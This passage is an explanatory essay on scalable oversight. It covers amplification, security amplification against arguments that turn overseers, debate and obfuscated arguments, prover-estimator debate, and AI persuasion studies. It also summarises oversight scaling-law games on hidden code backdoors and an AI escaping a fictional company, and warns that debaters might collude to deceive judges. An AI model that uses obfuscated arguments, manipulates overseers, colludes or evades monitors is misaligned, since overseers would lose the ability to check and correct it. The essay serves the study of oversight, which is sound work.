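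Translation is the best candidate so far for a real obstruction, but how much it obstructs depends on what workers may see. If a worker may read the whole sentence, an expert's translation is available at the first step, as part of ∅⁺. The only translation skill still out of reach is skill beyond any person's, which a program might acquire from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The expert's own skill is out of reach only if each worker sees less than the whole sentence, a restriction Christiano wants for safety.

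### One bad argument persuades every copy

Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him decide by majority, and their lapses are independent, the group goes wrong on only about three days in a trillion. But a clever argument that convinces one copy to sabotage the project will convince the other two as well. Christiano uses the term "attack" for a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, and "security amplification" for the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than its members.

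He proposed meta-execution, in which no worker needs to see the whole question. Ought illustrates it with a request to read a book and explain why somebody in it did something. A worker receives a message that refers to the request only by a pointer, #1. The worker looks up #1 and learns that it is the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. Word #2 starts with letter #4, and letter #4 is R. As in Christiano's earlier schemes, workers can also create and question other agents. Each lookup and message counts against a total budget of perhaps a billion operations. Once the team has an answer, more workers read it one character at a time, asking yes-or-no questions if necessary.

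With meta-execution, a team might work out what a sentence means without any member reading it. Suppose a worker fails disastrously on seeing the words "not playing solitaire". One worker might deal only with the claim that some x has some property y. Another might know that y is the absence of z, and a third that z means being engaged in a certain activity. Instead of just sending the phrase, an attacker has to engineer a situation in which the workers come up with it themselves, even though they choose their words partly at random. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

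Bad arguments are harder to guard against than bad phrases, because someone eventually has to evaluate the argument. The hope is that workers can do this abstractly, by checking whether a conclusion x follows from premises a and b, without reading the whole argument and being swayed by it. Christiano considered an argument that would get past even this. It convinces a worker, still seems convincing when the worker reviews an outline of how it did so, survives a review of that review, and so on. Such an argument would be an obstruction to security amplification, because no number of further rounds would make it harder to find. He couldn't construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survives every such review should be called bad.

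### Do questions get simpler as a team divides them?

Christiano's case for security amplification rests on a measure of complexity. It is defined using a person with no wish to do harm who picks a question at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person picks Q, the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q) bits, so a question picked one time in a thousand has a complexity of about 10 bits. Half the time, the person chooses another question at random first and then takes one of the N sub-questions that arise in answering it.

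The same sub-question can arise from many different questions. "When did this event happen?" might come up in deciding whether the event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that give rise to a sub-question Q′, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

We want Q′ to be simpler than the question Q it came from, so µ(Q′) has to be greater than µ(Q). This is certain if µ(Q) is less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, which means that someone who sees only Q′ has less than a one in 2N chance of guessing which question it came from. When N is 16, the limit is one in 32, or 1/2⁵, so each sub-question has to throw away about 5 bits of information about the original.

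The question about the date does this easily. But suppose the original question is "Should I do what this forty-page argument recommends?" and the sub-question is "Is this forty-page argument sound?" Anyone who sees the sub-question can guess the original, so the task is no simpler, and whoever answers the sub-question still has to assess the whole argument.

If every question above some level of complexity k₀ breaks into simpler ones, the workers at the bottom of the tree only see questions of complexity k₀ or less. They are safe if the simplest attack on an individual is more complex than k₀. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on an individual, and building groups out of groups makes the simplest attack more complex still. Christiano expected to need a better definition of complexity, and he hoped that all complex questions break down in this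 way.

He also estimated whether the simplest questions are safe. A person who generates a random question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 200,000 in a year, and ten people get through two million. He suspected that people looking for attacks on purpose would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance, so ten people could do the work of 20 million to 2 billion random draws in a year. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) to contain no attack against a thoughtful, well-briefed overseer, and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where between the two the attacks would begin.

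### How far machine arguments move people

These were guesses, and nobody has run the search he described. But there is now good evidence on how easily AI systems persuade ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems changed people's attitudes by 6.0 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. After debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

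The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

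People are harder to persuade when they see less, which is good news for Christiano's approach. But the AI systems moved attitudes by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments, and limits on length and speed reduced this by only 4.2 points, so the restricted AI probably still moved people by nearly ten. The participants were members of the public taking paid surveys, though, and a trained overseer who expects an attack should resist better. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among participants who answered again. That is less reassuring for oversight than for politics, because an overseer may approve a plan before the effect fades.

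The problem could also arise early in the chain of amplifications, while the assistants are still weak. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, which found that developers can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest ones. Catching false statements would not be enough. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that the assistants who summarise information for the person at the top can push that person towards almost any decision using only true statements.

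### How much should each worker see?

Giving workers only narrow questions protects them from attacks, but it also prevents them from using some skills. Suppose a skill requires taking in at least *s* bits at once, and the simplest attack on a worker requires *a* bits. If *s* is smaller than *a*, a limit between the two allows the skill and blocks the attack. If *s* is larger, no limit can do both. We can either let workers see more at once and risk manipulation, or let them see less and move every policy that depends on the skill from L into H.

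Christiano's figures give a rough idea of how tight this is. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words (about 100 bits), which is the number that made him feel unsafe. Most of these strings are gibberish, and an ordinary sentence has a probability far higher than one in 10³⁰, so its complexity is well below 100 bits. But the 27 bits he felt safe with are not quite enough to choose three words freely from the same list, which is too few for an expert translator to do much with.

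Dai pointed out that getting the skill from outside experts doesn't avoid the problem. If the system asks an expert large questions, it may corrupt the expert and then learn from the corrupted answers. If it asks only small ones, it won't learn everything it needs to know.

### A small core of reasoning

Christiano hopes that narrow questions are enough for reasoning, even if they are not enough for French. In that case the questions simpler than k₀ would form what he calls a "core". We could write down people's answers to all of them in a giant table and produce behaviour as sophisticated as we liked by looking up enough answers. If people can reason without limit, some core exists, because we could take every question a person can put into words in a lifetime, but nobody knows whether there is a small one.

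He expected a core to contain the steps by which people work towards answers to deep questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, but not the answers themselves. If amplification works well, he thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that we understand, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would make it much easier to verify what a system built on it was doing.

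A small table may be no use for defining good behaviour. A few dozen entries are enough to run a universal Turing machine, so workers who only look up entries can already compute anything computable, and Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to them. For a core to help, its entries would have to be real judgments by people who understood the questions, and combining those judgments would have to add ability without setting off a harmful search.

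If someone found a core like that, we would know that a team with enough time can understand general relativity even if none of its members can, and that no policy is in H just because the reasoning behind it is too hard for one person. Translation, and any other skill that a machine can learn from data but nobody can explain, would stay in H until the team learned it from outside.

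## How far do amplification and debate reach in proofs and experiments?

Proving anything about what teams of people can do is hard because nobody has a mathematical description of a person. Theorists therefore replace the person with a simple algorithm and ask what problems it can solve with help from much stronger machines. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) does this for amplification and for debate, a closely related method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

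In a debate, two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Only one can win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues expect strong players to go straight to the deciding point rather than list every beach and hotel. Similarly, a novice can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game, without understanding the moves. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

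### A judge with very little time

In the mathematical model, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. If n is 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

A judge working alone can settle only the easy problems, a class called P. If a machine proposes answers and the judge checks them, the judge can settle problems in the class NP. These include finding the factors of a large number, since the judge only has to multiply them. As far as anyone knows, letting an opponent object to the answer extends this to more problems, and allowing a reply to the objection extends it again. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems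 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof uses a standard theorem to write any problem in PSPACE as a statement of the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that …", ending in a condition that the judge can check quickly. Alice picks the values that follow "there is" and tries to make the condition true, while Bob picks the values that follow "for every" and tries to make it false. If the statement is true, Alice has a winning strategy; otherwise Bob does, so we learn the answer by seeing who wins.

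Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are six prime numbers up to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules make her divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong:

1. Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the three.
2. She says there is one from 9 to 12 and there are two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the two.
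3. She says there is one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob challenges the second pair.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15, the judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge had to do some small sums and test one number. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds. If Alice had said six and split it correctly between the halves, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. But Bob had to know at each step which half contained the mistake. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, and the model assumes that Bob can carry them out.

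### Recursion with and without a shared memory

Amplification also reaches PSPACE because, as Irving and colleagues point out, the class can be defined as the problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. Each further level of recursion doubles the number of steps, as in the permutation task from the 2018 experiments. A tree 100 levels deep can therefore follow a process for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, as long as a description of the process's current state fits in one message.

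Amplification can't get beyond PSPACE. A single computer could do the work of the whole tree by going through it one branch at a time, remembering only the questions between the top of the tree and its current position. This takes a great deal of time but only a polynomial amount of memory.

Christiano's "universal" scheme for amplification has a shared memory, so the state doesn't have to fit in one message. If each worker in the 100-level tree calls on two others, there are 2¹⁰⁰ workers at the bottom. If each carries out one step of a Turing machine, they can run any program that finishes in 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Workers organized this way can solve every problem in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. They can't do more, because exponentially many workers with polynomial time each can do only exponentially much work. EXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger, though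 nobody has proved this.

The extra reach may be of little use to someone who wants to define good behaviour. Without the memory, a worker's answer depends only on the question, so we can check it by asking another worker the same question. The memory makes the answer also depend on everything earlier workers wrote, and a single wrong symbol can spoil all the later work. Yudkowsky's objection to workers who copy symbols without understanding them also applies here.

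Debate can need fewer rounds than amplification. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate of two turns finds the best one, because Bob can beat any answer except the best by naming a better one. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds for a thousand destinations. Irving and colleagues note that debate's advantage disappears if the part of the amplified system that asks subquestions is trained to look for mistakes in the answers.

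### What the model leaves out

The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, such as one that can test whether a number is prime for the primes example. We can't choose a human judge's abilities, and the formal model leaves out human prejudice. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so Alice might open with a popular falsehood that Bob can refute only with a premise the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of competence in the judge, only the strength of the debaters limits what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are above that threshold.

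A judge may also have to follow an argument about concepts they have never heard of. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the dispute narrows to a single inference. The debaters agree that the free functor is a left adjoint of a certain kind of functor, that there is only one functor of that kind, and that left adjoints are unique. But Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that she is wrong, because the inference depends only on its logical form. It's much less clear how to judge a dispute about, say, whether a policy is humiliating, because someone who doesn't grasp that concept can't tell whether a sentence uses it correctly.

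Random events also cause trouble for debate. If a debate concerns a simulation that includes them, Alice can choose their outcomes so that each looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Bob then has no single false step to point to.

A question may also be too hard for the debate to settle. In that case, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and defends the admission. For example, Alice might say that a game can't be decided within 100 moves. She and Bob then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to finish the game and Alice trying to prolong it. If debates beyond human reach ended with such an admission, we would at least know the limits of what debate can settle. But Irving and colleagues concede that we might not notice when Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't show it.

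### Arguments that nobody can fault

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter a great deal. Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the questions were simple but counterintuitive, and most came from the book *Thinking Physics*. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents had no short way to rebut, and called these obfuscated arguments.

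The clearest example also concerns primes, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it in detail. Let x be the product of two enormous secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob has run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime without finding its factors, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. But to find out which, he would have to factor x, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently (RSA encryption depends on this). If he guesses wrong, he challenges a true claim and loses.

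Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can win without being more skilled than Bob. This counts heavily against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge also can't conclude that the argument has no flaw just because the debaters can't find one.

One solution is to stop dividing the argument up. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps of simulation to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. The paper also covers systems that behave randomly. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. For instance, a system that wrote a large program would have to explain how and why every piece works, although the judge needs to examine only part of the explanation.

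### Probabilities in place of a flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one. Instead, he gives a probability for each. Alice then has to pick one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she earns points only if she is right.

Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of Alice's claims about the ten intervals is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. He also says that exactly one is false, so the claim that x is prime has no chance of being true. Alice picks one of the ten claims at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so Bob defeats the argument without having to find the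 false claim.

If x is prime, all ten claims are true, and an honest Alice gains 0.1 whichever she picks. Her advantage is small and can shrink further each time the debate moves to smaller claims, so the rules raise the stakes each round. How fast the stakes must rise depends on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

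Their example is a review in which two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works. With 12 studies, that is eight. If two of the eight, chosen at random, always turn out to show the opposite, each has a one in four chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 12 steps, all of which must be correct, if exactly one step, chosen at random, always fails, each has a one in 12 chance of being wrong, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 12.

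With d levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/20,736 when ρ is 12. So the method is much better suited to arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence than to long chains of deduction. When an argument is too delicate, the judge rejects it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because no one could tell such an argument apart from an obfuscated one.

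The theorem also requires that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim in the argument and that human judgment is reliable on the smallest. Each claim can have only a few parts, because the amount of computing Bob must do includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The theorem covers fewer problems than PSPACE, because it applies only to yes-or-no questions where the right answer, yes or no, has a complete proof that someone with enough time could check, using human judgment for the elementary steps. If there is no such proof either that a policy's action is good or that it is bad, the theorem doesn't apply.

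Within these limits, a dishonest prover is guaranteed to lose on average to an estimator with comparable computing power, whether or not the argument is stable. Trainers can also tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked. If the payoff stays below the threshold, they know not to rely on the answers.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities (the chance that one part is true given the others). It should have used each part's probability separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

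### From handwritten digits to war games

The first debate experiment replaced the human judge with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained it to identify images from MNIST, a standard collection, from only a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and one claimed the correct digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing three pixels each, which they couldn't fake. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any one of them succeeded. With four pixels, the judge alone identified 48.2 per cent of the digits, and the honest player won on 85.2 per cent of the images.

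The liar had to name a digit in advance. Without this rule, the honest player's success fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four, because the liar could change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. The lies that still worked were mostly about eights and nines. For instance, a liar could fairly easily pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't point to the blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

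In the amplification experiments of the same year, no person divided up the work. Ought studied whether people can divide up work, under the name "factored cognition". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens factored cognition to the way a debate narrows to a claim that is easy to check.

Trials of debate with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) held debates of one or two turns about short stories, which did not make judges more accurate. Debate did help in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which used questions from the same collection but let debaters write freely, quote from the story and answer the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes a weakness in the 2022 trials, which let judges see the story for a short time instead of hiding it from them. It also describes later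 work with language models as debaters, in which both human and machine judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. This is encouraging, because judges would have become less accurate if stronger debaters had simply fooled them more often.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of 11. They compared skill at each game with a general rating based on which chatbot's answers people prefer.

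They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which became the trusted model for the next step, and so on. This resembles the chain of amplifications, and every step has to succeed. Ten steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time succeed together only 35 per cent of the time, but taking fewer steps makes the gap at each step wider. For a total gap of 400 points, the best number of steps gave these chances of success:

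| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help four other villagers find the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate does best, but a judge guessing at random would pick the right side in a single debate half the time. The trend on the main set of questions is a better reason for hope, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, however, stronger attackers gained much more than stronger overseers did. This was because the stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it more cleverly.

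All four percentages are estimates from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, not observed rates. In the programming games the models played, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer systems have long since overtaken. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the two debaters really oppose each other, and they warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

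### Every test needs an answer key

Scoring these experiments requires knowing the right answers. The digits came with labels, and the experimenters knew which program had a backdoor. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they used debaters who knew more than the judge in place of debaters who thought better, because machines in 2018 were worse than people at most tasks. They gave the debaters this advantage by hiding information from the judge.

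A judge who can't see a picture could understand it if someone uncovered it. The experimenter created the gap between judge and debater by hiding the picture, and can close it to find out who was right. The case that matters for defining good behaviour is one where nobody can close the gap. A debate might raise a judge's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent on questions with known answers, but we would have to assume that it works equally well on questions whose answers nobody knows.

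Most questions get into an answer key because someone found the answer, or at least followed an argument for it. A test made from such questions therefore leaves out those whose answers no human argument can reach, and a method could score perfectly on it and still fail completely on those questions. Some answers become known without anyone working them out, as when a forecast comes due, but this doesn't help with questions about what we ought to want. Failure on the test is more informative than success, because we have little reason to trust judges on questions we can't check if they go wrong on the ones we can.

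### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics partly avoids this problem, because a computer can check a proof even if nobody knew beforehand that its conclusion was true. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that software can verify each step. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines a stranger sending a supposed proof by letter. Reading it would take hours, and it might be nonsense. If the stranger had written it for a proof assistant such as Lean, the software could check the logic.

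Checking a proof needs no debate, because a simple machine can check what a powerful machine finds, as in the definition of NP. The check works however capable the powerful machine is and whatever its motives.

In 2026, OpenAI moved from problems with known answers to unsolved ones. In February, it tried the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. At least a couple had been open for years before their authors solved them. Even so, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By the summer, OpenAI was announcing solutions to problems that nobody else had solved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each problem had been open for at least a decade and that all ten results came with Lean proofs.

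On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

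Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. This is instability in the sense used in prover-estimator debate, since one wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

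For the results with Lean proofs, checking seems to have reached further than people could have by writing or even reading the proofs. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If a proof like that passes in Lean, we can know the theorem is true before anyone understands why.

The proof assistant Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from what someone typed in. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. They also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Nor can a proof assistant judge whether a result is relevant. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial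 College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought only seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal verification.

The same division would apply to a policy. If we could state in a formal language what it means for a policy to behave well, a machine might prove that a very capable policy does so, and a simple program could check the proof, however far the policy's abilities exceeded ours. But we would have to write the statement first, and Christiano turned to amplification because nobody knew how to write it.

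## Does "good behaviour" have a meaning for policies beyond that reach?

Suppose people push amplification and debate as far as they will go, and some policies still lie in H. A sceptic might argue that "good behaviour" then means nothing for those policies:

1. We can't directly specify good behaviour for a powerful policy.
2. Our only other standard is a chain of improvements that people endorse.
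3. No such chain enters H.
4. So we have no standard of good behaviour for policies in H.

The failures of mimicry, approval and written goals all support step 1. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth adds a more general reason to distrust written goals. Neth studies a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which everything we value uses up limited resources. In this model, a system that maximises an incomplete formula eventually pushes everything the formula omits to its lowest possible level, because that frees resources for what the formula includes.

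But anyone who says that such a system has made things worse is already relying on a standard, even though nobody has specified it. Neth points out that this standard can be modest. To say that the outcome is worse than the starting point, we need only an ordering of outcomes, and it can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

### Judging what we could not construct

People can often judge things they couldn't produce, and step 2 doesn't account for this. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and a simple program can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. Similarly, an amplified policy A⁺ might recognise that some policy C is better than A⁺ itself. C would not be reachable from A in one step, but a trainer could still reward C based on A⁺'s judgments, which would be a standard for C.

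Christiano thinks the gap between judging and constructing policies is probably superficial. This seems right when promising attempts are easy to find, but it is less convincing when almost every attempt is hopeless, as with the possible settings of even a tiny network. Ordinary training can find good settings without trying them all, so people may well have to judge policies they could never have constructed.

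Judging a policy is harder than judging a soup, though, because the ranking covers every situation likely to arise. If Christiano is right, counting the policies people can judge as well as those they can construct moves the boundary of H only slightly. If he is wrong, we have a standard of good behaviour for part of H. In either case, the sceptic can restate the argument for the policies that people can neither construct nor judge.

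### A boundary that moves

Step 3 is true by definition, but only relative to a procedure. In the permutation task, giving the human time for questions changes which answers people can reach, but not which answers are right. The sceptic could reply that H should contain only what lies beyond every procedure people could ever use, but nobody has shown that any policy meets that condition.

Even for a fixed procedure, step 4 doesn't follow, because a standard can be defined even when it is unknown. In Christiano's example of a random function f, a person who knows f but has time for only ten bits can't reach its value for an 11-bit string. That value is still definite, so a policy is right only if it gives that value.

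The sceptic's best answer is that f was defined for every string from the start. We want to know whether our values are also defined for every case.

### The definition of H already uses "better"

The reader rmoehn objected that Christiano's definition is circular, but the objection is a bigger problem for the sceptic's argument than for the definition. To put a policy C in H, we have to compare it with amplified policies. If our ranking covers C, we already have a standard for C and step 4 is false. If it doesn't, no amplified policy counts as at least as good as C, so C ends up in H only because we can't rank it. The sceptic's conclusion that we have no standard for C is then trivial, because C is in H only for lack of a standard.

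One way to remove the circularity is to treat the ranking as a fact about our preferences that holds whether or not anyone has worked it out, as Christiano's talk of what we would be happier with suggests. The ranking then no longer depends on what people manage to judge. But the sceptic's conclusion no longer follows either, because there is now a standard for H, although we don't know it. To keep the conclusion, the sceptic has to deny that our preferences extend that far.

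The other repair is to define H by capability alone. We could put a policy in H if it forecasts harvests better than any amplified policy can, whether or not we would be happy with it. This works only for abilities we can score without using our values, such as forecasting and chess, but not giving wise advice. It also means that step 4 no longer follows from step 3. A Go program can play far better than any team of people, but we still know what playing well means because the rules determine who wins.

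Capability seems the better way to draw the line, because it leaves open whether policies beyond that line can be good or bad. We can then test the claim that our preferences already rank those policies.

### Two standards that agree until it matters

If our preferences do extend into H, the obvious way to find out what they are is to start from the verdicts we can give. Neth has an example that shows what can go wrong. All value comes from happiness, x, and beauty, y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Compare a standard that counts only happiness with one that adds the two together. Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, and a policy raises happiness, at first without touching beauty:

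| Happiness | Beauty | Happiness plus beauty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If people can judge only the top three rows, both standards fit every verdict they give, because each row is better than the one above it by either standard. After that, all the resources are in use, and more happiness means less beauty. The rows then keep improving by the standard that counts only happiness, but they get worse by the standard that adds happiness and beauty, until the last row is worse than the starting point. Even perfect verdicts on the top three rows would leave open which standard to use for the rest, because those rows don't require a choice between happiness and beauty.

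Neth suggests stopping as soon as things start to get worse and then looking for a better formula. This requires only a general sense of whether things are improving. People would have that sense about the fourth row if it described an ordinary city. If the outcome is too complicated for them to assess, they lack that sense and can't tell when to stop.

### When limited verdicts are enough

Verdicts on simple cases do sometimes settle the difficult ones. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this happens for an evaluator who doesn't fully understand what an AI system has done. They describe each behaviour by how strongly it shows certain features. The evaluator gives each feature a weight, and the behaviour's value is the weighted sum of these strengths. But the evaluator can only score the features they believe are there.

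In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security vulnerability. To put numbers on it, suppose the evaluator's weights are −10 for a vulnerability and 3 for valid code. They give the faulty block 3 points, although by their weights it is worth −7. If their weight for a vulnerability were +10, all four scores would be the same, so nobody could tell from the scores whether the evaluator hates vulnerabilities or wants them.

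Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice. The evaluator gives it −7 points, which determines the weight. Anyone who knows what the evaluator missed in the earlier block can now correct that block's score.

If we know nothing about the weights in advance, the scores determine the value of every possible behaviour if and only if we can get the features of any behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of the features that the evaluator believed they saw in the examples. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to understand every case. For example, people already have a settled view of vulnerabilities, and it applies even to a vulnerability in a program far too long for anyone to read.

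Background knowledge can also replace a missing verdict. In one example, Lang and Forré try to learn what a child likes in a story from four features, including scariness and moral lessons. This normally takes four stories, but three are enough if we already know that the child's weight for scariness is the exact opposite of the weight for moral lessons. A well-founded assumption of this kind could settle cases in H that no evaluator could judge.

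These encouraging results give the best reason to think that our standard covers at least some of H, but they depend on having the right list of features. A feature that nobody has ever recognised can't have a weight in any verdict. Lang and Forré also note that a list containing only the feature "goodness" always fits the scores but is useless, because to apply it we would already have to know how good each piece of behaviour is. They accept that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, and propose taking a much larger list from the internal workings of AI models.

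### Plus, quus and the policies we have never met

The calculation about the code also assumes that a vulnerability has the same weight in the fifth block as in all future programs. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein contains an argument that seems to threaten assumptions like this. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus". x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise, so every answer you have ever given fits both plus and quus.

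The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, not how you know that you did. The question remains even if you have a perfect memory and make no mistakes in arithmetic. Kripke also gives a version in which the two functions agree on all numbers small enough for you to be disposed to add them, and differ on the rest. If we replace the small numbers with policies in L and the rest with policies in H, we get the doubt that what we have always meant by "good" may agree with ordinary goodness in L and reverse it in H.

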